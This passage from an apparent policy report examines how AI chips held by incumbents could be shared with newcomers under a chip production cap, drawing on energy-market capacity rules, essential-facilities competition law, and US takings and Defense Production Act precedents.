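The rule also deals with strategic withholding. A holder that owns power stations in the more expensive country might want to keep the line idle so that prices there stay high. But if it leaves its capacity unclaimed, the market uses that capacity, and if it claims the capacity, it must schedule power into that country itself. The second safeguard doesn't work for chips, because a holder can claim them and run filler jobs.

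A financial transmission right pays the same price difference but gives the holder no say over who uses the line. In a decision on the detailed rules, ACER (2025) questioned whether physical rights were still needed when financial ones were available. The revised rules still provide for physical rights. They cover deliveries from January 2026, according to JAO's *ACER Decision on TSOs’ proposal to amend the Harmonized Allocation Rules* (2025). The equivalent for chips would pay an incumbent the market rental while a neutral operator decided who used them.

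### A day-ahead market for chips

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and declares at noon that it will need 7,000 tomorrow. An operator offers the other 3,000 for 24 hours from midnight. At $5 per chip-hour, those 72,000 chip-hours would rent for $360,000. If the developer receives that money, it has a good reason to declare its needs honestly. Running filler on the 3,000 chips would cost it about $5,800 in electricity and forgo the $360,000, so only a developer that feared its rivals would do it.

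If a regulator copied the European gas limits, the developer could reclaim chips until it had 9,000. The new users would be certain to keep only 1,000 of the 3,000 released chips, and the other 2,000 would be interruptible. A stricter rule could guarantee them all 3,000, but a developer unsure whether it would need 7,000 or 9,000 would declare 9,000 to be safe. A better compromise might be to release all 3,000 and let the developer buy some back at the market price, as gas operators do when they have sold too much capacity.

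The rule would be easiest to run where one company owns the chips and another rents them. The cloud company could act like a pipeline operator, taking declarations from its tenants and reselling what they don't claim. It could also sell more capacity than it has. If it sold 1,000 extra chips at $5 an hour, and in one hour out of ten had to buy 1,000 back at $20, it would earn $5,000 an hour and pay out $2,000 on average. Google and Meta use many of their own chips. For those chips, a regulator would have to appoint an outside operator or trust the holder to serve its rivals fairly.

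### Work that fits into a day

Lent capacity is best suited to batch inference. This means running a trained model over a large amount of material when nobody is waiting for the answers. The user can split the job into ten-minute pieces, run them on however many chips are free, and lose very little work if some chips become unavailable.

Small experiments also fit. With 3,000 chips, 46 teams could each have 64, enough to test a training method on a small model. If each test took ten hours, the teams could complete 92 in a day. This could matter to a newcomer that has ideas to test but can't afford its own cluster.

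Day-ahead release does not suit a training run that needs 3,000 linked chips for 60 days. The run can save its progress and stop, but if all 3,000 chips were available only one day in four, it would take 240 days. The free chips might also be scattered around the building without fast links between them. Worse, the holder could let a rival get halfway and then declare that it needed all 10,000 chips itself. A newcomer training a large model would need a lease of several months, which is closer to the gas rules on surrender than to day-ahead release.

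### Interruption, security and start-up time

American pipeline rules offer a useful model for interruptions. Under FERC's *Standards For Business Practices Of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2002), a shipper that releases capacity can reserve the right to recall it, but a recall can't displace gas already scheduled unless the replacement shipper gets at least one chance to reschedule. An equivalent rule for chips would give users enough notice to save their work. If users of 3,000 chips save their work once an hour and lose the chips without warning, they waste 1,500 chip-hours on average. With half an hour's notice, they might waste almost none.

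Security is a harder problem than it is for gas, where one shipper's gas is interchangeable with another's. A company that borrows a rival's chips brings its data, and perhaps its unreleased model, into a building the rival controls. The holder must ensure that nothing of its own remains in memory and that the borrower can't reach the rest of its network. Wiping the chips between users and encrypting data during processing both help. A cautious newcomer would still probably keep its most valuable work elsewhere and use borrowed chips for work with public documents and openly available models.

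Start-up and shutdown times limit how short a lease can usefully be. If wiping, testing and loading take an hour at the start, and saving and wiping take half an hour at the end, a guest gets 22.5 useful hours from a 24-hour lease but only 2.5 from a four-hour one. Moving data can take much longer. Copying 100 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, nearly all of a 24-hour lease, so regular guests would need permanent storage near the chips.

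### Companies that already relist reserved GPUs

At least one company already sells something close to day-ahead release. BriefGlance's *Mithril Aims to Recoup Billions in Wasted AI Compute Power* (2026) describes Flexible Reservations, a service the computing company Mithril launched in March 2026 for customers who want to pause work on GPUs they have reserved. Mithril saves the job, wipes the GPUs and offers them on its spot market, where prices vary and buyers accept that their work may be interrupted. The original customer earns credits for each hour somebody else uses the GPUs. Mithril promises to restore the job within minutes when that customer wants to resume.

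Early customers include the coding-tool company Cursor, LG AI Research and the Arc Institute. Mithril cites estimates that 20 to 60 percent of reserved GPU capacity is unused at any time. However, it has an interest in a high figure, and BriefGlance mostly repeats Mithril's announcement. The promise to restore jobs within minutes also comes from Mithril and may not hold for very large jobs.

Still, if the service works roughly as described, the technical steps in the 10,000-chip example are already practical for moderate amounts of hardware. Customers take part to earn credits, which they can spend on more computing or newer chips. Under a cap, the most important holders might not want the credits, and many run their own data centres, where no company like Mithril can pause a job and hand over the machines.

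## A duty to deal with rivals: the essential-facilities doctrine

A market for unused chips helps newcomers only if the holders take part. Competition law can occasionally force a holder to deal with a rival, even when none of its chips are idle. The American rule, called the essential-facilities doctrine, obliges a monopolist to share something its competitors cannot do without, and European courts have developed a similar test. A company that could not rent chips under a production cap could sue without waiting for new legislation, but it would probably lose, mainly because several companies hold large numbers of chips and each could point to the others as alternative suppliers.

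### The American cases

The doctrine began in St Louis, where a group of railroads had bought the two bridges and the ferry that were the only ways to take a train across the Mississippi. A fourth crossing would have been prohibitively expensive to build. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court chose to leave the group intact but ordered its members to admit any other railroad as a joint owner on equal terms, or to let that railroad use the crossings for much the same charges as they paid.

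Maurer and Scotchmer argue in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* that the Court wanted to preserve the savings from running the crossings together. They stress that the company running the crossings charged only enough to cover its costs. If it could have charged more, the owners could have set an equally high price for everyone, including themselves, and shared the profits.

Otter Tail, an electricity company, served 465 of the 510 towns in its market. When its franchises expired, several towns voted to set up their own systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power that other suppliers were willing to sell them. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to sell the towns wholesale power and to carry power from other suppliers. The company did not have to supply anyone at a loss, and the federal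 power regulator had to approve the terms.

Ten years later, a federal appeals court in Chicago decided a case about the long-distance telephone company MCI, which needed connections to AT&T's local networks. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, from the blog of a technology trade group, quotes the court's test. It has four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
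3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, but a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report noted that the Court later placed the decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The department has since withdrawn that report.

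That later remark comes from *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its local telephone network. The Court gave three reasons for caution. Forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing. Judges would have to set prices, quantities and other terms, which they do badly. Rivals who must negotiate with each other may collude. The Court added that a telecoms regulator could already order access, so applying competition law as well would bring little benefit. It said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and it neither adopted nor rejected it.

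Lower courts can still use the four-part test, but Maurer and Scotchmer observe that judges now make an effort to decide cases on other grounds. Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote a standard treatise on American competition law, would abolish the doctrine.

### The European cases

European law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain refused to license their programme listings to a publisher that wanted to combine them in one weekly guide. Viewers wanted such a guide and nobody sold one, so the Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings.

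*Bronner* (1998) set a stricter limit. A small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court pointed out that the publisher could also sell papers by post and through shops and kiosks. The publisher also had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper with as many readers as its rival's, not just for one as small as its own.

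*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into areas for reporting medicine sales. The Court held that refusing to license such intellectual property is abusive if it blocks a new product that customers want, excludes all competition in the market concerned and has no justification. In *Microsoft* (2007), a lower EU court ruled that Microsoft must give competitors the information their server software needed to work with Windows. The court accepted that a refusal could meet the new-product condition by hindering technical development, even if nobody could identify a particular product it blocked.

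The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) combine these rulings into a test for facilities that a dominant company developed solely for its own use:

- The facility is indispensable. The company asking for access cannot realistically duplicate it, for physical, technical, legal or economic reasons, cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, and needs it to enter the market or remain viable. A substitute normally defeats the claim, even if it is less convenient.
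- The refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the company asking.
- The owner has no objective justification.

If the refusal concerns intellectual property, it must also limit technical development. That condition could apply to the software that runs on chips, but not to the chips themselves.

### Facilities built for others to use

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union made some refusals easier to challenge. Google's Android Auto lets drivers use certain phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel asked Google to make its charging-station app work there, Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, provided that the owner developed the platform for others to use and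 that it would make the app more attractive to consumers. The owner can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the work needed to provide access within a reasonable time, and may charge for it. Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *Italy*.

*A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* criticises this reasoning, arguing that making a company deal with a rival it has never supplied interferes more with its property and its incentive to invest than making it treat an existing customer fairly. The article would limit the ruling to digital platforms. The European Commission instead applies it to any "input", a term that covers goods and infrastructure.

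If that reading is correct, a newcomer would have an easier case against a cloud company than against an AI developer that uses all its chips itself. Amazon and Microsoft bought most of their chips to rent out, while Meta has mainly used its own. A court could put SpaceX's Colossus 1, now leased entirely to Anthropic, in either group, depending on whether it looked at why SpaceX built the facility or how SpaceX uses it now.

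The law therefore gives holders a reason not to lease spare chips to competitors. A company that leases them out might lose the protection of *Bronner*, which it could keep by leaving them idle. American law has a similar effect, since under *Aspen Skiing* a company runs the greatest risk of liability when it stops dealing with a rival it has dealt with before. If SpaceX refused to renew Anthropic's lease at the market rent, Anthropic would have a better case than a startup that SpaceX had always turned away. Holders who expected a cap might avoid leasing to competitors before it started. The law imposing the cap could prevent this by stating that leasing chips voluntarily does not create a duty to continue.

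### Whether any holder is dominant

The European Commission treats a lasting market share of 50 percent or more as evidence of dominance, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40 percent. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's share is below about half. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and on those figures no company is close to these thresholds.

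A production cap could change how a European regulator interprets a given market share. The Commission accepts that a company with less than 40 percent of a market can be dominant if its competitors face serious capacity limits, and it lists quotas among the barriers to entry. It also warns that large shares in a fast-growing market may soon disappear. Under a cap they would disappear more slowly, so a 35 percent share would be better evidence of lasting power than it is today.

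The newcomer could also argue for a narrower market. Suppose that companies offer 100,000 chips worldwide in linked blocks large enough to train a frontier model, and one holder owns 60,000 of them. It has 60 percent of that market, even if it owns only 5 percent of all AI chips. The holder would reply that developers can split training between several sites, or that its competitors could connect their smaller clusters. The court would probably rely on engineers' testimony to settle this point.

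Several companies can also be dominant together. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market and operate roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centres. A joint share above half makes companies dominant only if they act as one towards everyone else, which they can do without an agreement. A regulator would have to show that they could settle on a common policy and detect and punish any company that broke it, and that competitors and customers could not undermine it.

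A cap would make some of this easier to prove, because outsiders could not quickly add chips and a public register of chip owners would help the big companies watch one another. But the Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely brought cases of this kind, and SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google look like the opposite of a common refusal. *Terminal Railroad* would be a closer precedent if the incumbents set up a jointly owned pool of chips and excluded everyone else.

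### Whether a newcomer could manage without the chips

Suppose five companies each have a suitable block of 10,000 chips, and a newcomer asks all five for a lease. If they all refuse, each can argue in court that the other four could have supplied the newcomer, so its own chips were not indispensable. Every refusal may then be lawful under *Bronner*, unless the newcomer can prove collective dominance.

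Small customers would have an even weaker case. A startup that wanted 64 H100s in 2026 could choose from many providers, and being unable to afford the market rent would not count as a refusal. The strongest claimant would be a well-funded developer that needed thousands of linked chips and could show that nobody would lease them on viable terms.

A cap is strong evidence that the newcomer cannot duplicate the facility, because the Commission accepts legal obstacles as well as physical and economic ones. *Bronner* helps the newcomer on this point. The Austrian publisher lost partly because a larger newspaper might have been able to build a second network, but under a binding cap even a company as rich as Google could not order another five million chips.

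However, the cap limits total production, not any one company's purchases. Suppose it allows a million chips a year. A newcomer that needs 10,000 can bid for them or buy used ones, since that is only 1 percent of the year's output. One that needs 500,000 would have to buy half the year's output, and rivals would probably outbid it for much of that. The Commission considers how long duplication would take, so a court might accept that the larger newcomer could not build its own cluster soon enough to compete.

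The newcomer must also show that the refusal could eliminate it as an effective competitor, though it need not be about to close. In *Microsoft*, the court held that surviving in a few niches does not count as effective competition, so an AI company that could train only small specialised models might meet this condition.

### Whether full use is a defence

Otter Tail argued that it needed its power lines for its own customers. According to the Department of Justice, the Supreme Court rejected that argument because no engineering problem prevented the company from supplying the towns as well. A holder of chips making the same argument would likewise need evidence that it had none to spare.

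A genuine shortage should count for more. The electricity law at the time of *Otter Tail* did not let the regulator order a company to enlarge its power stations or to make sales that would impair service to its existing customers. The trial court also kept the power to change its order if sharing threatened that service. A company could also cite a shortage under the fourth element of the American test, feasibility.

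The European Commission's examples of justifications for refusing access do not include a lack of spare capacity, though the list is not exhaustive. The dominant company bears the burden of proof and must also show that its refusal is proportionate. A holder whose chips all serve paying customers would probably have a good defence. A holder that filled its chips with low-value experiments would have a weaker defence, but the court would have to judge the value of those experiments, and the same difficulty makes filler work hard to police.

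The doctrine also doesn't tell a judge how to allocate chips that are already busy. A railroad bridge can carry an extra company's trains between the existing ones, but if 1,200 chips must serve 2,000 possible uses, every newcomer that gets access displaces another user, perhaps another startup. The American and European tests establish whether one company may demand access, but not how to choose among fifty companies that all qualify.

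### How far forced sharing discourages building

The most common objection to a duty to deal is that companies will build less if they must share what they build. The European Commission adds that a rival with guaranteed access has less reason to build an alternative. Both are good reasons for caution in an ordinary market, but they are much weaker when the law already stops companies from building.

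In the earlier example, a chip costs $2 per hour of use to supply and rents for $2 without a cap or $5 with one. Suppose an access duty costs the owner a fifth of the chip's rental income.

| | Rent before the duty | Owner's earnings after it | Effect on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2.00 | $1.60 | Below cost, so factories make fewer until the rent reaches $2.50 |
| Cap of 200 new chips | $5.00 | $4.00 | Above cost, so factories still sell all 200 |

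Under the cap, the duty to deal reduces the owner's scarcity rent and leaves the number of chips unchanged. Output would fall only if the duty cost owners more than $3 an hour, or if it were so unpredictable that nobody wanted to own a chip.

But a chip cap does not limit electricity, cooling, networks or software, and holders still need a reason to improve them. Suppose a better network would make 100,000 chips 10 percent more productive. At $5 per chip-hour, the improvement is worth about $438 million a year. If the holder must lease 30 percent of its chips at a rental that ignores the improvement, it keeps only about $307 million of that, and an upgrade costing $350 million a year would no longer be worthwhile. A regulated rental that covered such upgrades would largely restore the incentive to make them, but someone would have to verify their cost.

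Chips bought before the cap raise a different problem, because their owners may have expected sole control when they paid for them. Sharing those chips can't reduce the number already built, so the incentive argument is weak for past purchases. It is stronger for future investments, such as power stations, if investors conclude that governments will wait for an investment to succeed and then change the terms. Spiwak made a similar complaint about the treatment of EchoStar.

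Announcing the duty early would be fairer and would make stockpiling before the cap less attractive. That would be a drawback in an ordinary industry, but a government about to limit chip production may welcome it.

European law also considers who bore the risk. The Commission treats an input bought in a competitive process like one the company developed itself, so a holder would not lose protection merely because Nvidia made its chips. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Essential Facility Doctrine and Google Android Auto (Case C-233/23)* (2025) points out that the strict test may not apply to a facility built with public money, since the owner took no entrepreneurial risk. A heavily subsidized cluster would therefore be easier to open to rivals than a privately funded one. A newcomer might extend this reasoning to the scarcity rent, which the owner would earn because of the law rather than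 by taking a risk, but no court has gone that far.

### Duties written into a statute

Court cases are also too slow for hardware that ages as quickly as chips. MCI was negotiating for connections in 1972, but the Seventh Circuit did not decide *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* until 1983. The court agreed that AT&T had negotiated in bad faith, which may have delayed MCI by a year and a half. But it set aside the $1.8 billion award because the jury had not separated the harm done by unlawful conduct from that done by lawful competition. Enel launched its app in 2018 and waited until 2025 for the European ruling.

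A legislature can avoid much of this delay by imposing the duty in advance. Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, have long had to serve the public without unfair discrimination. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and treat customers alike. Congress applied a similar approach to telecommunications in 1934. Nobody had to prove first that a railway was a monopolist or that a customer would go out of business.

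Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, argued in 2024 for applying these older tools to AI, including the cloud companies that supply its computing. Ramzanali, who works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has drafted legislation based on similar ideas. It would require cloud companies to serve all customers and prohibit them from using prices or the quality of service to harm competitors. A separate provision would bar them from owning AI models or applications that depend on their clouds. The proposal was designed for the market of 2025, without a chip cap in mind.

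The duty to serve everyone would have to change under a cap, because there would not be enough chips. The law would have to specify whether customers should compete on price, wait in a queue or each receive part of what they asked for. A duty to treat customers equally works better in a shortage. If a cloud company had to cut deliveries by 20 percent, for example, it could cut its own AI team's share by 20 percent too.

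Equal prices would achieve much less. Suppose Google's cloud business charged both outside customers and Google's own AI developers $5 per chip-hour. The developers' payments would stay within Google, so the developers could sell their services at a loss on paper and drive out competitors who had to pay the full price.

European law calls this tactic a margin squeeze and already has a test for it. Suppose a dominant holder charges rivals $5 for a chip-hour, and a service that uses one chip-hour costs another $1.50 to provide. If the holder sells that service for $6, an equally efficient rival matching that price loses 50 cents on every sale. The Commission can treat this as an abuse even if the chips are not indispensable, but it must still prove dominance. Separating the cloud business from the AI developer would remove the motive, since an independent cloud company gains nothing by harming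 its customers.

Ramzanali's proposal exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company runs for itself. The exemption would make the law easier to administer, but it would leave out Meta's own data centres. Under a cap, it would also give other companies a reason to stop renting out chips and keep them for their own work. A duty based on the number of chips a company controls would be harder to avoid.

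The law would also need to be explicit, because investors and newcomers could not rely on a chip rule that changed with each administration. The FCC has repeatedly imposed and repealed rules requiring broadband companies to treat internet traffic equally, and in 2025 an appeals court rejected the legal basis for the latest version.

A statutory duty to grant access would affect later competition cases differently in the United States and Europe. In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court treated the existence of a regulator as a reason for courts not to intervene. In Europe, if a company already has a legal duty to share a facility, a newcomer no longer has to meet the *Bronner* requirement of proving that the facility is indispensable. An EU chip law with even a modest access duty would therefore make private lawsuits easier to win.

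### What competition authorities have found

Ramzanali considers the cloud market unhealthy because it is concentrated, the largest companies compete with their own customers, and switching providers is difficult and expensive. He cites studies by authorities in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended a further inquiry into Amazon and Microsoft.

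Both companies disputed this. Microsoft said that the cloud market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and pointed to record investment. It was defending its own business, but some evidence supports it. Specialist companies such as CoreWeave have grown quickly by renting out GPUs, and SpaceX became a major supplier within months. The combined share of the three largest cloud companies is also not unusual. Ramzanali puts it at about the same level as the shares of the top three American airlines (63 percent) and broadband providers (68 percent). But most of this competition comes from companies buying more chips, which a production cap would restrict.

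Regulators have so far done more studying than enforcing. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for the OECD, describes enforcement by member countries as limited, with some investigations under way. It recommends that authorities hire technical experts, examine partnerships between chip, cloud and AI companies, and consider supporting public computing resources. Later in the month the paper came out, the EU began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the extra obligations of its Digital Markets Act.

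The Commission's guidelines of September 2026 mention AI computing power as a possible barrier to entry, but do not suggest that any company must share its chips. Much of the official work on cloud services has concerned the cost of moving data and the difficulty of changing providers. Under a cap, a newcomer could be free to move its data and still be unable to get the chips to process it.

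## The legal power to take or lease purchased chips

Airport slots and spectrum licences are conditional permissions, but a company that bought chips before a production cap owns them outright. American and European law both let a government take or control such property, but the government usually has to pay for it.

Confiscating idle chips would be the easiest measure to challenge, because the owner loses the chips entirely. A forced lease lets the owner keep title, though that may not make much legal difference in the United States. Attaching a duty to chips that manufacturers have not yet sold is safer, but it doesn't cover the chips incumbents already own.

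### Taking goods and taking access

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government takes property for itself or hands it to someone else, it must pay, however good its reasons. If it only restricts what an owner may do with the property, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure, and the government usually wins.

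The case closest to a chip cap concerns a federal committee that could order raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, without payment, to keep prices stable. It demanded 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. The committee sold the raisins abroad or gave them away, and returned any profit to the growers, but in one of those years there was none. The Horne family refused to hand over any raisins and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

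In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking. The Constitution protects goods as fully as land, and it was still a taking even though the growers might receive a share of the profits. The Hornes could also raise the taking as a defence to the fine, without having to pay first and sue afterwards. A chip owner fined for refusing a forced lease might well do the same.

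The Court accepted that a plain limit on production might cost a grower just as much without being a taking of this kind. So it would probably cost a government less to order a company to switch off 10,000 idle chips than to order it to lend them to a startup, even though lending would do more good.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the duty to pay to part-time access. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year to talk to workers. Six justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to exclude people from their land, and that the limited hours affected only how much compensation was due. This access came to about 4 percent of the hours in a year, so limiting a chip rule to a small share of each machine's time would not by itself remove the duty to pay.

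### Whether remote use of a server counts

Neither opinion mentions computers. The raisin committee carried goods away and the organisers entered a building, but a newcomer leasing a chip remotely does neither. A government could therefore describe a forced lease as a rule about how owners use their equipment, similar to the duties of a railway or telephone company.

The owner has the better argument if the lease covers a whole chip, because the owner can't use that chip while the newcomer's program runs, and the government has chosen who can. *Cedar Point* also relies on older rulings that the government must pay when it temporarily takes a lease, or when its aircraft repeatedly fly low over a farm without landing. In those cases, the loss of control matters more than the physical contact.

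Cloud companies are in a weaker position. The Court distinguished the farms from a shopping centre that already admitted 25,000 people a day, whose owner had to let people hand out leaflets. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), it held that rent control was not a physical taking where the owners of mobile-home parks had chosen to rent to tenants. A rule forbidding a cloud company to refuse a rival's order would probably count as regulation of a business open to customers. If the same rule covered a data centre that a developer keeps for its own research, it would look much more like the taking in *Cedar Point*.

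Helping newcomers would probably satisfy the "public use" requirement. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Court let Hawaii force large landowners to sell plots to their tenants because a few families owned so much of the land. Justice Thomas argued in *Horne* for a stricter reading, under which the government must use the property itself or give the public a legal right to use it. A lease to one chosen startup might fail that test, but no other justice joined his opinion.

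### Losing property by neglecting it

American law contains a use-it-or-lose-it rule for private property. Under an Indiana statute, if the owner of a right to minerals beneath someone else's land did not use it for 20 years, the right lapsed and passed to the owner of the surface. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Texaco v. Short* (1982) and required no compensation, because the owners had lost their rights through neglect.

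Mineral owners in Indiana could keep an unused right by filing a statement that they still claimed it. A chip law with the same exception would release only chips that their owners had forgotten. Without the exception, the law would penalise owners who knew about their chips and wanted to keep them, and *Texaco* gives much less support for that. Indiana's law also applied only after twenty years without use, which is several times the useful life of an accelerator.

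A tax on idle chips would be legally simpler, since ordinary taxes are not takings. A tax of, say, $3 per idle chip-hour would give owners a reason to lease or sell their idle chips, but also to run filler workloads on them. The government should be careful about waiving the tax for owners who hand chips to a chosen newcomer, because in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) the Court scrutinised payments that a permit authority demanded as an alternative to giving up land.

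### Conditions on newly sold chips

A government that licensed every new chip could make the buyer agree to lease the chip out if it stood idle. The buyer would know the terms and could offer less for the chip, so the buyer would struggle to claim that the duty had upset its expectations.

American courts might still object. The government argued that the Hornes accepted the raisin scheme by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that the government cannot treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a favour and demand property in return. It distinguished an earlier case in which pesticide makers had to disclose trade secrets to get a licence: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." If a law capped chips because too many of them would be dangerous, chips would be more like the pesticides than the raisins.

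Under *Cedar Point*, the condition must also be related to the harm that the permit controls and roughly proportionate to that harm. Inspections to check whether a chip is training a forbidden model would easily meet this test. A duty to lease to rivals is less certain to meet it, because the duty is meant to protect competition, while the cap is meant to limit dangerous computing. Congress could strengthen the connection by stating in the same law that the cap would otherwise entrench whoever bought chips first.

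The government avoids most of this difficulty if it owns the chips before it sets the terms. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court distinguished a Maryland scheme that charged oyster packers a tenth of their shells, because the oysters had belonged to the state. A government with the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe would be in the same position as Maryland.

Conditions on new chips take effect slowly. With 1,000 existing chips and 200 new ones a year, the conditions would cover half of all chips after five years if none wore out. An old chip would sell for more than an identical new one because it came without conditions, which gives early buyers a further advantage. A registry would also have to track each chip so that the conditions bind later owners. Otherwise, the first buyer could escape them by selling to an affiliate.

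If a government took over a company's order for chips that had not yet been delivered, it would probably owe the company for the value of the contract. During the First World War, the US government took over a ship being built for a private customer. The Supreme Court held that it had taken the customer's rights under the contract, which had fixed a price well below the later market level. The government would probably owe nothing for a cap that only prevented delivery. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a steel buyer received nothing when the government requisitioned the mill's output and so made the buyer's contract impossible to perform.

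### Paying for a scarcity the government created

The government normally has to pay market value as compensation. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 before a cap and sells for $90,000 afterwards, ignoring depreciation. If the government has to pay $90,000, the owner collects the full $60,000 scarcity rent from taxpayers or from whoever gets the chip. Two cases from the 1940s suggest ways the government could pay less.

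*United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned a worn-out steam tug that Cors bought from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942. He spent about $5,700 on repairs and did some of the work himself. That October the government requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. Cors wanted $20,000, and a lower court awarded $15,500. About $5,000 of that amount came from the wartime growth in harbour traffic and the government's own need for vessels.

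The Supreme Court ruled that the government need not pay for a price increase caused by its own special demand. The government should deduct any increase caused by its need for such vessels, its earlier requisitions or a likely future requisition, but not a general rise in prices. The Court called the excess a "hold-up value". The justices sent the case back because the lower court had not worked out how much of the $5,000 came from each cause.

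For chips, a narrow reading of *Cors* would save the government little. If its purchases for a public pool had added $10,000 to the price, it could deduct that $10,000 and pay $80,000. The other $50,000 of the increase would come from a limit on supply, which the Court did not consider. The government would argue that it created that value too. Congress might help the government by copying the shipping statute in *Cors*, which excluded any increase due to "the causes necessitating the taking". A shortage under the cap would be the reason for taking the chips, so that wording could exclude the increase it caused. But the Court said only that the wording matched the Constitution on the facts before it.

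*United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) concerned goods that the government requisitioned after capping their price. The company held 17 million pounds of black pepper, most of which it had bought cheaply in the 1930s to sell when prices rose. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds and offered the ceiling price of 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, and a lower court awarded 15, partly because the company could have kept the pepper until price controls ended.

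The Supreme Court allowed only the ceiling price, even though the lower court had found that the pepper cost the company 12.7 cents a pound. It considered guesses about post-war prices too speculative. It also worried that higher awards would encourage owners to withhold essential goods until the government requisitioned them, which only those with money and storage space could do. A large developer with spare chips would have the same incentive and means to wait.

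A government could follow this example by capping the sale price of all chips at $30,000 before it took any. However, the Court relied on the fact that most wartime traders had to sell, so the ceiling was all they could expect to receive. Many chip owners never intend to sell. If a company could earn $90,000 by running its own service on a chip, the ceiling would understate its loss. The Court left open exceptions for special hardship, and such owners would surely ask for one.

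The more recent raisin case favours the owners. The government wanted the Court to consider what the Hornes' raisins would have sold for without the price-support programme. Five justices refused and applied market value. Justice Breyer and two others would have sent the case back, because taking some raisins might have raised the value of the rest enough to compensate the growers. On that view, a company with 10,000 chips whose value had risen from $300 million to $900 million might be owed little for losing 2,000 of them, because its remaining 8,000 would still be worth $720 million.

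| Basis for compensation | Payment per chip | What the government would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, as in *Horne* | $90,000 | Only the current price |
| *Cors*, for government purchases only | $80,000 | Its own buying added $10,000 |
| *Cors*, extended to the cap | $30,000 | Limiting supply is equivalent to inflating demand |
| *Commodities Trading*, with a $30,000 ceiling | $30,000 | The ceiling is fair to owners who use their chips |

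For 100,000 chips, the highest and lowest figures differ by $6 billion. Without a price ceiling, an American court would probably start from $90,000 per chip, because *Horne* also involved a government scheme that restricted supply. The ruling is not decisive, since the government had already put a market value on the raisins when it set the fine.

A government might also argue that the scarcity rent never belonged to the owner. In a 1956 case about riverside land, the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay for the land's value as a site for generating power, because it treated the river's flow as part of the public domain. That argument is weak for chips, because the government would control how many new chips factories could make but has never owned the existing ones.

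### Hoarding and allocation under the Defense Production Act

The US already has a law against hoarding. Section 102 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 forbids people from accumulating scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs, or for resale above prevailing market prices. It applies only to materials the president has designated. A wilful violation carries up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is less than the price of one leading AI chip.

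Section 101 is more useful because it lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for national defence. "Services" could plausibly include computing time. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

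President Trump invoked the hoarding section in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the health department designated masks, ventilators and other medical supplies under it. Within days, federal agents found about 192,000 N95 respirators held by a Brooklyn dealer. The government ordered the dealer to supply them and sent them to health workers in New York and New Jersey. The Justice Department announced that the owner would receive their pre-pandemic fair market value.

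That price was more favourable to the government than *Cors* clearly allows, because much of the increase came from hospitals and frightened citizens rather than federal buying. The episode still shows that officials can move stockpiled goods to new users in days. Unlike masks, though, racks of chips often can't be used as soon as they arrive.

A president could probably use the Act to get computing for the armed forces or for defending the power grid against cyberattacks. Leasing chips to startups so that they can compete with Google is harder to describe as national defence, even though the Act defines the term broadly. A developer accused of hoarding would also argue that its idle chips were a reasonable reserve for busy hours. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so a lasting chip programme would be better off with its own statute.

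### The GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers

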